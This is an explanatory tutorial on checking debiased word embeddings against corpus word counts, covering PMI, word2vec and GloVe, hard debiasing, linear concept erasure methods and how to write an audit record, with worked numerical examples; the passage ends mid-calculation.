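# Checking debiased word embeddings against how words are actually used

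## Word vectors, word counts and the meaning of "unbiased"

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. Software learns the numbers from the words that occur around each word in a corpus, a large body of text. The idea goes back to linguists of the 1950s such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, who held that words with similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Embeddings became a routine part of language software after 2013, when a team at Google released word2vec, a fast program for learning them.

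The vectors also pick up regularities in how the text describes groups of people. In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe a 2016 finding that, in word2vec vectors trained on news text, the occupation nearest to "computer programmer" minus "man" plus "woman" was "homemaker". Results like this led researchers to develop debiasing methods, which edit the vectors so that words such as "nurse" or "programmer" are no longer associated more with one gender. A common way to check the result is geometric and uses only the edited vectors. Another is to count words in the original text. The two checks can disagree, and knowing how counts become vectors helps explain why.

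### From text to a table of counts

The simplest embedding of a word is a row of counts. Choose a window, say four words on either side, and go through the corpus. Each time "pie" falls inside the window around "cherry", the count for that pair goes up by one. The result is a co-occurrence table, with a row for each word and a column for each word that can appear near it. An earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2024), prints a small corner of such a table, counted from Wikipedia:

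| | pie | sugar | data | computer | result | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 25 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 486 |
| strawberry | 60 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| digital | 5 | 4 | 1,683 | 1,670 | 85 | 3,447 |
| information | 5 | 13 | 3,982 | 3,325 | 378 | 7,703 |
| total | 512 | 61 | 5,673 | 4,997 | 473 | 11,716 |

The totals cover only the rows and columns shown, to keep the arithmetic simple. A real table has tens of thousands of rows and columns, and most of its cells are zero.

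Raw counts are a poor guide to how strongly two words go together, because common words turn up near everything. "Information" occurs with "data" 3,982 times and "cherry" with "pie" only 442 times, yet few readers would call "cherry" and "pie" the looser pair. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

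PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

For "cherry" and "pie", the observed probability is 442/11,716, or 0.0377, while chance would give 0.0415 × 0.0437, or about 0.0018. The ratio is roughly 21 and the PMI is 4.38. For "information" and "data", the ratio is 1.07 and the PMI is 0.09, barely above chance. "Cherry" and "computer" have a PMI of −6.7. Negative values are unreliable unless the corpus is enormous, so many programs replace them with zero, which gives a measure called positive PMI.

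The same correction matters when the columns are "she" and "he". If a corpus mentions men twice as often as women, a word that writers apply to both at the same rate will have about twice as many "he" neighbours as "she" neighbours, and a raw count will make it look male.

Two rows can also be compared with each other. Cosine similarity does this by multiplying the rows entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the lengths of both rows:

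cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

A cosine of 1 means that the two rows point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that no column is nonzero in both. With only the columns for "pie", "data" and "computer", the cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information". Dividing by length keeps frequent words, whose rows are longer because their counts are larger, from looking similar to everything.

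### How word2vec and GloVe compress the table

A row with tens of thousands of entries is awkward to work with, so most embedding methods replace it with between 50 and 1,000 numbers. The most direct way is to apply singular value decomposition to the positive-PMI table. This standard technique keeps the directions along which the rows vary most and drops the rest. *A comparison of correspondence analysis with PMI-based word embedding methods* (2024) compares this approach with GloVe.

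Word2vec's skip-gram algorithm with negative sampling never writes the table out. It gives each word two vectors of random numbers, one for its role as the target and one for its role as a neighbour, and then works through the text pair by pair. In the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam", the pair "apricot" and "jam" is real. The program draws a few random words as false partners, for instance "matrix" and "Tolstoy". It estimates the probability that a pair is real as σ(c · w), where w is the target's vector, c the neighbour's, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It then adjusts the vectors to reduce the loss

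L = −[ log σ(c_jam · w) + log σ(−c_matrix · w) + log σ(−c_Tolstoy · w) ]

Each step moves the vector for "apricot" a little towards the one for "jam" and away from those for the false partners. Words that repeatedly appear with the same neighbours end up with similar vectors. When training ends, users keep the target vectors and either discard the neighbour vectors or add them to the target vectors. Skip-gram never builds a count table, but Jurafsky and Martin cite Levy and Goldberg's result that it implicitly optimises a function of one with PMI-type weights.

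GloVe, short for Global Vectors, starts from the finished table. Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, write its target as

v_w · u_c + b_w + b_c ≈ log #(w, c)

Here #(w, c) is the number of times the two words occur together, v_w and u_c are the vectors to be learned, and the two b terms account for some words being more common than others.

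With a few hundred numbers per word, neither method can reproduce every cell exactly. The vectors hold a smoothed version of the table, in which each word's values also reflect the counts of words with similar rows. This smoothing is much of what makes the vectors useful in practice, because it fills in information about a rare word from its near-synonyms. It also means that nobody can tell from a vector how often "nurse" occurred near "she".

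### Projection on a bias direction

An auditor measures gender in the vectors along a bias direction. In an invented example where each vector has two numbers, "she" is (4, 5) and "he" is (1, 1). Subtracting "he" from "she" gives (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the bias direction, (0.6, 0.8). If "nurse" is (2, 1), its dot product with the bias direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, and the positive sign means it leans towards "she". The projection of "nurse", the part of its vector that lies along the bias direction, is 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).

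Subtracting the projection leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with the direction is zero. The edited vector is now geometrically neutral, and this subtraction is the core of hard debiasing. In practice, researchers estimate the direction from several word pairs. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, average the absolute value of the projection over a list of gender-neutral words and call the result "direct bias".

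### Words that meet and words that share company

"Toronto" and "Melbourne" have similar vectors because both occur near words such as "downtown", "suburbs", "airport" and "mayor", even though few sentences mention both cities. Words that share surrounding words in this way have a second-order association, whether or not they ever occur together. "Toronto" and "Ontario" also have a first-order association, because they often occur near each other in the same sentence.

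The two kinds of association can differ widely. In 24 million words of the newspaper *Le Monde* from 1999, *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarities* (2008) counted 131 occurrences of "internet" and 94 of "web", but no co-occurrences of the two. *Minimalistic Unsupervised Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (2022) reports the same pattern in learned vectors. The words closest to "Seattle" included "Dallas", "Denver" and "Pittsburgh", which rarely occur with it. Conversely, "American" and "population" often occur with "raccoon", but their vectors are not close to its vector, because both words also appear in many other contexts.

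The distinction complicates measures of gender bias, because the cosine between "nurse" and "she" depends on all the context words the two share. When Rekabsaz and colleagues analysed such a comparison for Wikipedia, the context words that moved "nurse" most towards the female side were "midwife", "nurse", "matron", "nursing" and "Filipina". Several of these have no gender in their definition. A word can therefore lean female in the vectors because it occurs near other words that lean female. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) reports that in a corpus of film and television subtitles, "evil" occurs relatively more often near male words, but the embedding measure gives it a female lean.

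Apsel and Jones (2025), in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, tried to separate the sources of bias in embeddings. They took ten associations, eight of them about social groups, that earlier work had found in GloVe vectors using the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares average cosine similarities between sets of words. They then replaced the cosine with a measure of direct co-occurrence and, separately, with a measure of shared neighbours, both computed on 67 million words of web text. Nine of the ten associations were significant in direct co-occurrence and five in shared neighbours. The tenth, which compares words for mental and physical illness, was significant only in shared neighbours. So counting words that occur together will usually, but not always, find a stereotype that the vectors contain.

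### Three things "unbiased" can mean

A person who calls the word "nurse" unbiased may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A word may be neutral by definition. The definition of "nurse" doesn't specify a gender, but the definition of "congresswoman" does. A dictionary or a panel of readers can settle whether a word is neutral in this sense. Rekabsaz and colleagues classed 17 of the 496 occupation words they studied as female-specific, 9 as male-specific and the other 470 as neutral. Debiasing methods rely on such judgements to decide which words to edit.

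A word's vector can be neutral in the sense that its projection on the bias direction is zero or close to it. This depends only on the vector and the chosen direction, so editing the vector can quickly make it true.

Alternatively, the usage may be neutral, meaning that in some stated body of text the word occurs with each group about equally, after allowing for how often the text mentions each group. Establishing this requires counting. "Usage" can refer to either the people a word appears near or the people who write it, and a corpus without information about its authors can only provide evidence about the people a word appears near.

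None of the three guarantees another. The definition of "nurse" does not constrain how often journalists write it next to "she", and editing a vector changes no sentence in the corpus. Even before editing, vectors and counts may show gender associations of different strengths. Jurafsky and Martin write in their textbook that gendered terms become more gendered in embedding space than in the text behind it. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found that for most words skip-gram, on average, adds no gender association beyond what the training text contains. The two statements are compatible because the first is about gendered terms and the second is about most words, but it would be a mistake to assume that every vector exaggerates the association in the text.

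Uneven usage is not always a fault, since some of it follows the make-up of the workforce. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* found a correlation of 0.69 between a count-based measure of how female an occupation word is in Wikipedia and the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States. Whether a system should reproduce this skew is a separate decision.

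### "People" in web text

"Person" and "people" are clearly gender-neutral by definition. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested whether such words are also neutral in use. They used fastText vectors trained on over 630 billion words from a May 2017 web crawl. FastText is related to word2vec but also uses fragments of words. They listed 30 words for people ("someone", "humanity"), 38 for women and 36 for men. For each word for people, they calculated its average cosine similarity to the words for women and its average similarity to the words for men.

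The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women. The average gap in cosine was only 0.017, but it was consistent enough across words to give a standardised effect of 0.465, which by convention counts as medium. The effect was smaller but in the same direction for 538 personality traits (0.286), a separate list of 178 traits (0.194) and 252 verbs (0.264). Words for women were also closer to traits stereotypical of women than to traits stereotypical of men, while words for men were about equally close to both.

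The pattern remained when Bailey and colleagues removed words like "he", which English writers have long used for a person of unknown gender. That usage alone would tie "he" to "person". The pattern also held in GloVe vectors and in a corpus of biomedical text. Words for men were not significantly more frequent than words for women in the web corpus.

The study is good evidence that "person" appears in contexts more typical of "man" than of "woman". It is weaker evidence about how often writers use "person" to refer to a man, because every comparison uses cosines between vectors, which mix direct association with association through shared neighbours. Earlier studies had found "he" more often than "she" in news and books, but the researchers considered such counts ambiguous, for the grammatical reason above, so they chose vectors instead. Because the findings come from word vectors, an audit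 of embeddings cannot use them as an independent check.

### Newer representations, and the problem in one example

The vectors described so far are static, so "mouse" has the same vector whether the text is about rodents or computer equipment. The language models in use in 2026 compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, based on the sentence around it, and sentence-embedding models produce one vector for a whole sentence or passage. Researchers apply the same geometry to both. They take sentences that differ only in "he" and "she", estimate a direction from the differences between their vectors, and measure or subtract the projection of other vectors onto that direction. Because "nurse" no longer has a single vector, an auditor has to choose test sentences as well as words. Results from static vectors may not hold for these newer models. Kresin and colleagues, for instance, discuss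 the embeddings in large language models in their introduction, but their experiments cover only GloVe, word2vec and fastText.

The difficulty is still easiest to see with static vectors. Suppose a team trains embeddings on Wikipedia and lists occupations that are neutral by definition, including "nurse". The team subtracts each word's projection on the he–she direction, confirms that every projection is now zero, and passes the list as neutral. A colleague then counts how often "nurse" occurs in the same text near eight female words ("she", "her", "woman", "daughter" and so on) and near their eight male counterparts. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* reports such a count on the 2014 English Wikipedia, where "nurse" is 273% more likely (about 3.7 times as likely) to appear near the female words than near the male ones. Both results are correct. The zero may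 be the figure that matters if the list is going to a system that reads only the edited vectors, but it isn't evidence that the text treats nurses of both sexes alike, because the count shows that it doesn't.

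## What a debiasing method changes and what it guarantees

The team in the "nurse" example used the subtraction at the core of hard debiasing, the best-known method for editing word vectors. Other methods build neutrality into training, or edit the vectors until a classifier can no longer recover gender from them. Each method guarantees something different, and narrower than the word "debiased" suggests.

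### Hard debiasing, step by step

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) set two aims for reducing bias. Neutral words such as "nurse" should be equally far from "he" and "she". Gender should also have less influence on how close neutral words are to each other. Before debiasing, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", should keep their gender. The researchers used word2vec vectors trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word, and first scaled every vector to length 1.

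The method starts from defining pairs, which are pairs of words whose meanings differ mainly in gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten. Three are pairs of pronouns or possessives (she/he, herself/himself and her/his), two are family words (mother/father and daughter/son), four are general words for the sexes (female/male, woman/man, girl/boy and gal/guy), and one is a pair of names, Mary/John. A single pair would be unreliable because a word's other uses also affect its vector. "Man", for example, is also an exclamation and a verb ("man the station"). To check the pairs, the researchers asked crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition and for words that are so by stereotype. Sorting these words by whether they lay closer to "she" or to "he" matched the workers' classification for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones.

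The ten differences, such as "she" minus "he", do not point in exactly the same direction, so the program finds the line that fits them best. It subtracts each pair's average from both of its vectors, then runs a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. In the news vectors, one component explained most of the variation, far more than it would for random vectors, so the researchers took it as the bias direction. The method can also use several components, which together form a bias subspace.

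Next, someone has to decide which words should be neutral. For each word w on that list, the program subtracts the projection w_B and scales the result back to length 1:

w_new = (w − w_B) / |w − w_B|

Suppose each word vector has three numbers and the bias direction is (1, 0, 0), pointing towards "he". A word whose first number is negative then leans female, and subtracting the vector's projection onto the bias direction sets that number to zero.

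| word | original vector | after subtraction | after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (−0.5, 0.8, 0.3) | (0, 0.8, 0.3) | (0, 0.94, 0.35) |
| captain | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

All three words are now geometrically neutral. But "nurse" and "receptionist" are still close neighbours, since the cosine between them has only fallen from 0.95 to 0.94. They were similar in their second number as well as their first, and the method doesn't change the second. Similarities of this kind help explain why researchers could still cluster words by gender after debiasing.

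The last step, equalising, edits the defining pairs. It is necessary because a word with zero projection on the bias direction can still be closer to "he" than to "she", or the reverse. Suppose "she" is (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and "he" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The edited "nurse", (0, 1, 0), has zero projection, but its cosine is 0.6 with "she" and 0.8 with "he". Equalising replaces the parts of the two vectors outside the bias direction with their average, (0, 0.7, 0). It then gives them equal and opposite values along the bias direction, chosen so that both vectors have length 1 again. "She" becomes (−0.71, 0.7, 0), "he" becomes (0.71, 0.7, 0), and "nurse" has a cosine of 0.7 with each.

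This construction guarantees that every neutralised word has exactly the same dot product with both members of every equalised pair, and lies at exactly the same distance from both. That fully meets the aim about "he" and "she".

The guarantee does not extend to the relations among neutral words, for which Bolukbasi and colleagues could only offer examples. They ranked occupations along the line from "football" to "softball". After debiasing, "receptionist" and "waitress" were no longer among the five nearest to "softball", while "infielder" and "major leaguer" were. They also used the vectors to generate 150 analogies to she/he. Crowd workers judged 19% of these stereotypical before debiasing and 6% after. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

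Equalising also removes some real differences in meaning. For example, "grandfather" has a legal sense, as in "to grandfather a regulation", that "grandmother" lacks, and equalising the pair removes that distinction. Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a softer version that gives up some neutrality to stay closer to the original vectors, but it was less effective at removing stereotyped analogies.

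### Gender-neutral GloVe

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, changed the training instead of editing finished vectors. Their gender-neutral GloVe reserves one coordinate of each vector for gender and tries to keep gender out of the rest. It adds two terms to GloVe's usual loss:

J = J_GloVe + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_D pushes words that are male by definition away from words that are female by definition on the reserved coordinate. For each neutral word, J_E squares the dot product of a gender direction and the word's vector without the reserved coordinate. The program estimates the gender direction from a list of word pairs at the start of each pass through the data. Anyone who wants vectors without gender can delete the reserved coordinate after training.

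Training balances the J_E penalty against fitting the co-occurrence counts, so it makes the projections smaller but doesn't guarantee that any of them reach zero. For occupation words, Zhao and colleagues measured an average projection on the he–she direction of 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in the gender-neutral version and 0.019 in GloVe after hard debiasing. Hard debiasing may have fallen short of zero because the direction it removes is fitted to ten word pairs and isn't quite the he–she direction. It may also have left some occupation words unedited.

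Gender-neutral GloVe is better than hard-debiased GloVe at preserving gender in words that are gendered by definition. Zhao and colleagues tested which of four word pairs best matched he/she in each set of vectors. The right answer was a pair such as waiter/waitress, and the wrong ones included a stereotype such as doctor/nurse. Gender-neutral GloVe was right 97.7% of the time and hard-debiased GloVe 84.1%. On 40 questions built from two pairs that the training had not used as seeds, the scores were 75% and 25%, though two pairs are limited evidence for a comparison.

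### Linear concept erasure

Hard debiasing and gender-neutral GloVe both depend on a direction that comes from hand-picked word pairs, while linear concept erasure starts from labels. Each vector in a data set has a label, such as "male-leaning" or "female-leaning", and the method edits the vectors so that no linear classifier can recover the label. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label based on the total.

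*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the embeddings, then removes the direction the classifier used. The rounds continue until a new classifier can't predict the label. The researchers labelled 15,000 GloVe words as male- or female-leaning by their projection on the he–she direction, and added 7,500 neutral words. Before INLP, a linear classifier could tell the two gendered groups apart perfectly. After 35 rounds, a new one was only 49.3% accurate, no better than chance.

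They also compared ten learned directions with the ten differences that Bolukbasi and colleagues picked by hand. A linear classifier was 80.7% accurate after removal of the hand-picked differences and 54.4% accurate after removal of the learned directions. Words evidently differ by gender in ways that pairs like she/he do not capture.

INLP can do a lot of damage to a model's representations. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used it to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, an early language model. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still predict parts of speech better than chance. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17 dimensions.

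LEACE relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess under any convex loss function, including the one used in logistic regression, if and only if every labelled group has the same average vector. With two groups, LEACE therefore only has to remove the one direction that separates the two averages. It first rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, then removes the separating direction and undoes the rescaling. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other linear edit, with or without a constant shift, achieves the same guarantee with a smaller average squared change to the vectors.

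Two groups of words can have equal averages and still differ. Suppose that, after erasure, two female-leaning words have the values −2 and 2 on some coordinate, and two male-leaning words have −1 and 1. Both averages are zero, and logistic regression trained on these four words predicts 50% for each. But the rule "female if the value is more than 1.5 away from zero" classifies all four correctly. Even a single cut-off at 1.5, placed by hand, gets three of the four right, because the guarantee covers average loss, not the accuracy of every possible cut-off.

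After INLP had reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to chance, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network that recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) surveys earlier methods that also target nonlinear classifiers and finds that most offer only limited guarantees.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that LEACE is guaranteed to equalise the averages only in the sample used to fit it. A logistic regression trained and tested on that sample will score at chance by construction, so its score is not evidence about new data. An auditor should hold back some labelled words for testing.

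A guarantee for a whole data set also doesn't necessarily hold for its parts. In an example from Ravfogel and colleagues, gender may be unrecoverable across a full set of biographies from many professions but recoverable among the nurses alone. A proof by He and colleagues shows that this is sometimes unavoidable. If a binary task label is associated with a binary attribute such as gender, no edit can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each task label without also destroying the linear signal for the task. Their experiments used images, but the proof applies to vectors from any source.

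In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) tried to limit the loss of useful information. Their method, SPLICE, meets the same condition as LEACE for the attribute and also keeps the covariance between the vectors and a chosen task label exactly as it was. This is possible as long as the directions linked to the attribute and those linked to the task do not overlap, even partly. In Llama 2 7B, a language model, they removed stereotypes about professions while trying to keep factual gender, such as that of "waitress". Both LEACE and SPLICE nearly eliminated the effect of stereotype on whether the model continued with "he" or "she". However, LEACE weakened the effect of factual gender, and SPLICE made it stronger than in the original model, so preserving a covariance does not guarantee that a model's behaviour stays the same.

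The extra condition does not always matter. Holstege and colleagues proved that LEACE and SPLICE lead to identical predictions if someone trains a new linear classifier on the edited vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

### A theorem in favour of the geometry

None of these guarantees is about a corpus. But Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, subtracting projections is equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. This theorem is the best argument for taking a zero projection seriously.

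Their definition of "unbiased" concerns the table of co-occurrence statistics behind the vectors, which they call M. For skip-gram, M holds PMI values minus a constant, and for GloVe it holds log counts. Given a list of word pairs, a word w is unbiased if

M[w, x] = M[w, y] for every listed pair (x, y)

With PMI values and the pair she/he, this means w is as likely to appear near an occurrence of "she" as near an occurrence of "he", which the previous section called neutral usage. The definition doesn't separate stereotypes from meanings, so "queen" counts as biased too.

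The theorem applies to every word outside the listed pairs. Subtract from its vector the projection on the span of the pair differences, meaning all the directions that can be made by combining them. The table rebuilt from the edited vectors is then unbiased for those pairs. The proof takes four steps:

1. If the target and neighbour vectors reproduce the table perfectly, then M[w, x] = w · x_c, where w is the target vector of one word and x_c the neighbour vector of the other.
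2. The cells for x and y are therefore equal exactly when w · (x_c − y_c) = 0.
3. Assume that every neighbour vector is the target vector of the same word multiplied by a fixed number λ. Then w · (x_c − y_c) = λ w · (x − y).
4. The edited w is at right angles to every pair difference x − y. The right-hand side is zero, and the two cells are equal.

The two-number vectors from the previous section illustrate this. With "she" at (4, 5), "he" at (1, 1) and "nurse" at (2, 1), the cell for "nurse" and "she" is 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13, and the cell for "nurse" and "he" is 3. After the subtraction with λ = 1, "nurse" is (0.8, −0.6), and both cells are 0.2.

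If the conditions hold, a projection of zero means that the vectors are what one would get from text that uses the word evenly. That text is hypothetical, and the corpus the team used still has its original counts.

### Where common practice breaks the conditions

Real embeddings hold only a smoothed version of the table, so they never meet the first condition, perfect reproduction. The theorem gives no bound on how unequal the two cells can be when the fit is imperfect.

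The assumption in step 3 is also an idealisation. Ethayarajh and colleagues presented it in the published proof as a consequence of perfect reconstruction. In the revised version, they add that the move from target to neighbour vectors must preserve the relative geometry of the whole space and contain no reflections. In the revised text of *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, which supplies this step, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) call such conditions idealised and argue that they can have explanatory value without holding exactly.

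There is some evidence against the assumption for skip-gram. Mimno and Thompson (2017) found that its target vectors occupy a narrow cone pointing away from the neighbour vectors, whereas the two sets would point the same way if one were a scaled copy of the other with a positive λ. This may matter less than it seems, because the proof only uses differences between neighbour vectors, and a constant shift between the two sets would cancel out. The finding does not settle whether those differences line up with the corresponding differences between target vectors.

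Hard debiasing breaks two further conditions by design. One is that the vectors must not be normalised (scaled to length 1) before debiasing. Bolukbasi and colleagues normalised them, following common practice. Normalising discards the vectors' lengths and can change the bias direction. In the two-number example, "she" minus "he" is (3, 4), and "nurse" leans towards "she". After scaling, "she" is (0.62, 0.78) and "he" is (0.71, 0.71). The difference becomes (−0.08, 0.07), and "nurse" now leans towards "he". The example is extreme because "she" starts out more than four times as long as "he". Real pairs probably differ much less, but the theorem still doesn't apply to them after normalising.

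The subtraction must also cover the full span of the pair differences. Ten pairs can span up to ten directions, and hard debiasing usually removes only the first principal component. In the three-number example, "he" minus "she" is (1.4, 0.2, 0), and its dot product with the edited "nurse", (0, 0.8, 0), is 0.16. "Nurse" is therefore still more strongly associated with "he" than with "she" in the table, even though its projection on the bias direction is zero. Equalising does not fix this, because it changes the target vectors of "he" and "she", while the theorem's table uses the original neighbour vectors.

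Even a subtraction that met every condition would remove bias only with respect to the listed word pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of embeddings debiased with man/woman alone. These may still be biased with respect to policeman/policewoman, because the difference between those two word vectors need not match the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman".

Standard hard debiasing therefore still guarantees equal distances, but the theorem does not apply to it. A team can come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions by leaving the vectors at their original lengths and removing the full span, though the fit to the table will still be imperfect.

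### Choosing the words to neutralise

These methods need a list of words that should be neutral, and mistakes in the list can spoil the result even when the subtraction is done correctly. If "queen" is on the list, the vectors lose the analogy between king/queen and man/woman. *OSCaR* (2020) gives the example that a projection can weaken the links between "pregnant" and the words "female" and "mother". A system may need those links to work out whom a pronoun refers to. A stereotyped word that is missing from the list keeps its original bias.

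Bolukbasi and colleagues identified gender-specific words and counted everything else as neutral. They used dictionary definitions to pick 218 gender-specific words out of 26,377, trained a linear classifier on them, and applied it to the full vocabulary of 3 million words and phrases, which gave 6,449 gender-specific words. The classifier's overall accuracy was well above 99%, but high accuracy is easy to reach when nearly all words are neutral. Its F-score, which combines the share of gender-specific words it found with the share of its choices that were right, was only 0.627 out of 1.

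Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the resulting gender-specific words included "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" but not "godfather". They proposed a different rule that uses two directions, one from defining pairs such as man/woman and one from stereotyped pairs such as doctor/midwife. This rule debiases a word only if its dot product with the stereotype direction is larger in absolute value than its dot product with the defining direction.

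They then compared the two ways of choosing words, with the same subtraction in both cases, and counted how many strongly gendered analogies survived:

| how the words were chosen | appropriate analogies kept | biased analogies kept |
|---|---|---|
| original list, extended by a classifier | 16.5% | 80.0% |
| rule with two directions | 94.9% | 36.7% |

With the original list, debiasing did roughly the opposite of what its users wanted. The rule did much better, but more than a third of the biased analogies remained. The figures may overstate how well the rule works, because one of its directions comes from stereotyped analogies, the same kind of item used to test it. The comparison still shows how much the result depends on the list, since nothing else differed.

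No word list will suit every use. Bolukbasi and colleagues called their choice of words for the list subjective and recommended adapting it to the application. Zhao and colleagues noted that medicine and social science sometimes need the gender information that debiasing removes.

### What an auditor should write down

An audit record should let someone else recompute every number in it. It should include all the defining pairs, how the direction was computed from them (from one pair, an average or a stated number of principal components), whether the vectors were normalised before or after the edit, and which sign corresponds to which group. If the auditor measures along the same direction that the method removed, a result of zero only confirms that the software ran correctly. Measuring along a second direction, built from pairs that the method did not use, is a more informative check.

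The record should include the word list as a file, the rule that produced it, and the words the rule excluded. Otherwise, a stereotyped word that a classifier wrongly labeled gender-specific will keep its gender bias and be left out of the average without anyone noticing.

The tolerance, which is how far from zero a projection can be and still count as neutral, needs to be compared with the unedited vectors. For 327 occupation words in the Google News vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average absolute cosine with the gender direction of 0.08 before any debiasing. An auditor who accepts an average below 0.1 would therefore pass the unedited vectors. Reporting the largest single value also helps, because an average can hide a few words that lean strongly toward one gender.

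Finally, the record should make an exact claim, not a general one such as "The embeddings are unbiased." For hard debiasing, an auditor could write: "In the edited file, each of the 327 listed occupations has an absolute cosine below 0.001 with the first principal component of the ten listed pairs." For concept erasure, the claim should specify the labels, the type of classifier and the held-out data: "On 3,000 labelled words not used for fitting, logistic regression predicts the gender label no better than always guessing the larger group." The phrase "equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus" should appear only with the pairs it refers to, and should be described as an approximation because no real embedding reproduces its table exactly.

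## Measuring the same words in the text

An auditor has to count words in text to learn how people use them, because even an exact record of the edited vectors does not show this. The result depends on which text the auditor chooses, and on whether the auditor is studying how people write about a group or how members of the group write.

### Choosing what to observe

To check vectors against the text they came from, an auditor should count words in the training corpus, as in the "nurse" example. The vectors and the counts then come from the same sentences, so any disagreement between them must come from the training, the debiasing edit or the measures. Teams that download ready-made vectors often can't get the training corpus. They can count words in similar text instead, but a disagreement may then only reflect differences between the two corpora.

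An auditor who wants to predict a system's inputs should count words in the kind of text it handles, such as job adverts or patient notes. Words may be used quite differently there than in the text the embeddings were trained on. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) ranked 62 occupations by their association with male and female words in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire. "Secretary" was among the most male, next to "engineer" and "surveyor", probably because news agencies write a lot about secretaries of state and very little about office staff. A company that uses these vectors to sort adverts for office jobs would learn little from counts in newswire.

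Employment figures, census data on names and people's ratings of words can help check whether an association follows the world or people's beliefs about it. Sutton and colleagues compared the gender associations of occupation words with the ratio of men to women in each job, taken from official British employment statistics, and found a correlation of 0.57. After they subtracted each vector's projection on the difference between "himself" and "herself", the correlation was 0.178 and no longer significant. The edit evidently weakened an association that tracked the labour market. Employment figures can't replace counts from the text, though, because writers may mention women in an occupation more or less often than women's share of the jobs would suggest.

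### Words about a group and words by its members

To check whether women use a word more than men do, the auditor compares the word's rate in texts by women with its rate in texts by men. A count of the word near "she" can't show this. Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, made such a comparison for 409 works of fiction in the British National Corpus.

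The two measures can give opposite results. "Wife" refers to a woman and often occurs near "she", but in first-person writing men probably use it more than women do. The appropriate measure depends on whether the system reads text about people or text written by them. Counting words near "she" and "he" suits a system that reads news reports about people. Job applicants, however, write most of their applications themselves and rarely call themselves "she" or "he". For a system that screens applications, counting words near these pronouns would produce very little data and would miss words that male and female applicants use at different rates.

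### A ratio of two rates

A simple measure for words about a group comes from Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, an earlier version of the paper behind the "nurse" count. Let A be a list of female words and B a list of male words. The measure is the word's PMI with A minus its PMI with B. The word's overall probability is part of both and cancels out:

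bias(w) = PMI(w, A) − PMI(w, B) = log [ P(w | A) / P(w | B) ]

P(w | A) is the share of tokens (running words) near female words that are w. Dividing by the number of tokens near each group's words corrects for how often the text mentions each group. The logarithm is natural, whereas PMI earlier used base 2. A value of zero means the word appears at the same rate near both groups' words, and a positive value means it leans female.

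Suppose an auditor finds these counts for some word:

| | the word | other tokens | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| near female words | 120 | 399,880 | 400,000 |
| near male words | 150 | 899,850 | 900,000 |

The word occurs 120 times near female words and 150 times near male words, but its rate is higher near female words, at 3.0 per 10,000 tokens compared with 1.67. The ratio of the female rate to the male rate is 1.8, and its logarithm is 0.59, so the word leans female.

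To estimate the uncertainty, Valentini and colleagues replace the ratio of probabilities with an odds ratio, which divides each count of the word by the count of other tokens instead of by the total. Since nearly all tokens are other words, this makes almost no difference. In the example, the odds ratio is (120/399,880) / (150/899,850), or 1.8002. Statisticians have a standard formula for the standard error of a log odds ratio:

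SE = √( 1/120 + 1/150 + 1/399,880 + 1/899,850 ) ≈ √( 1/120 + 1/150 ) = 0.122

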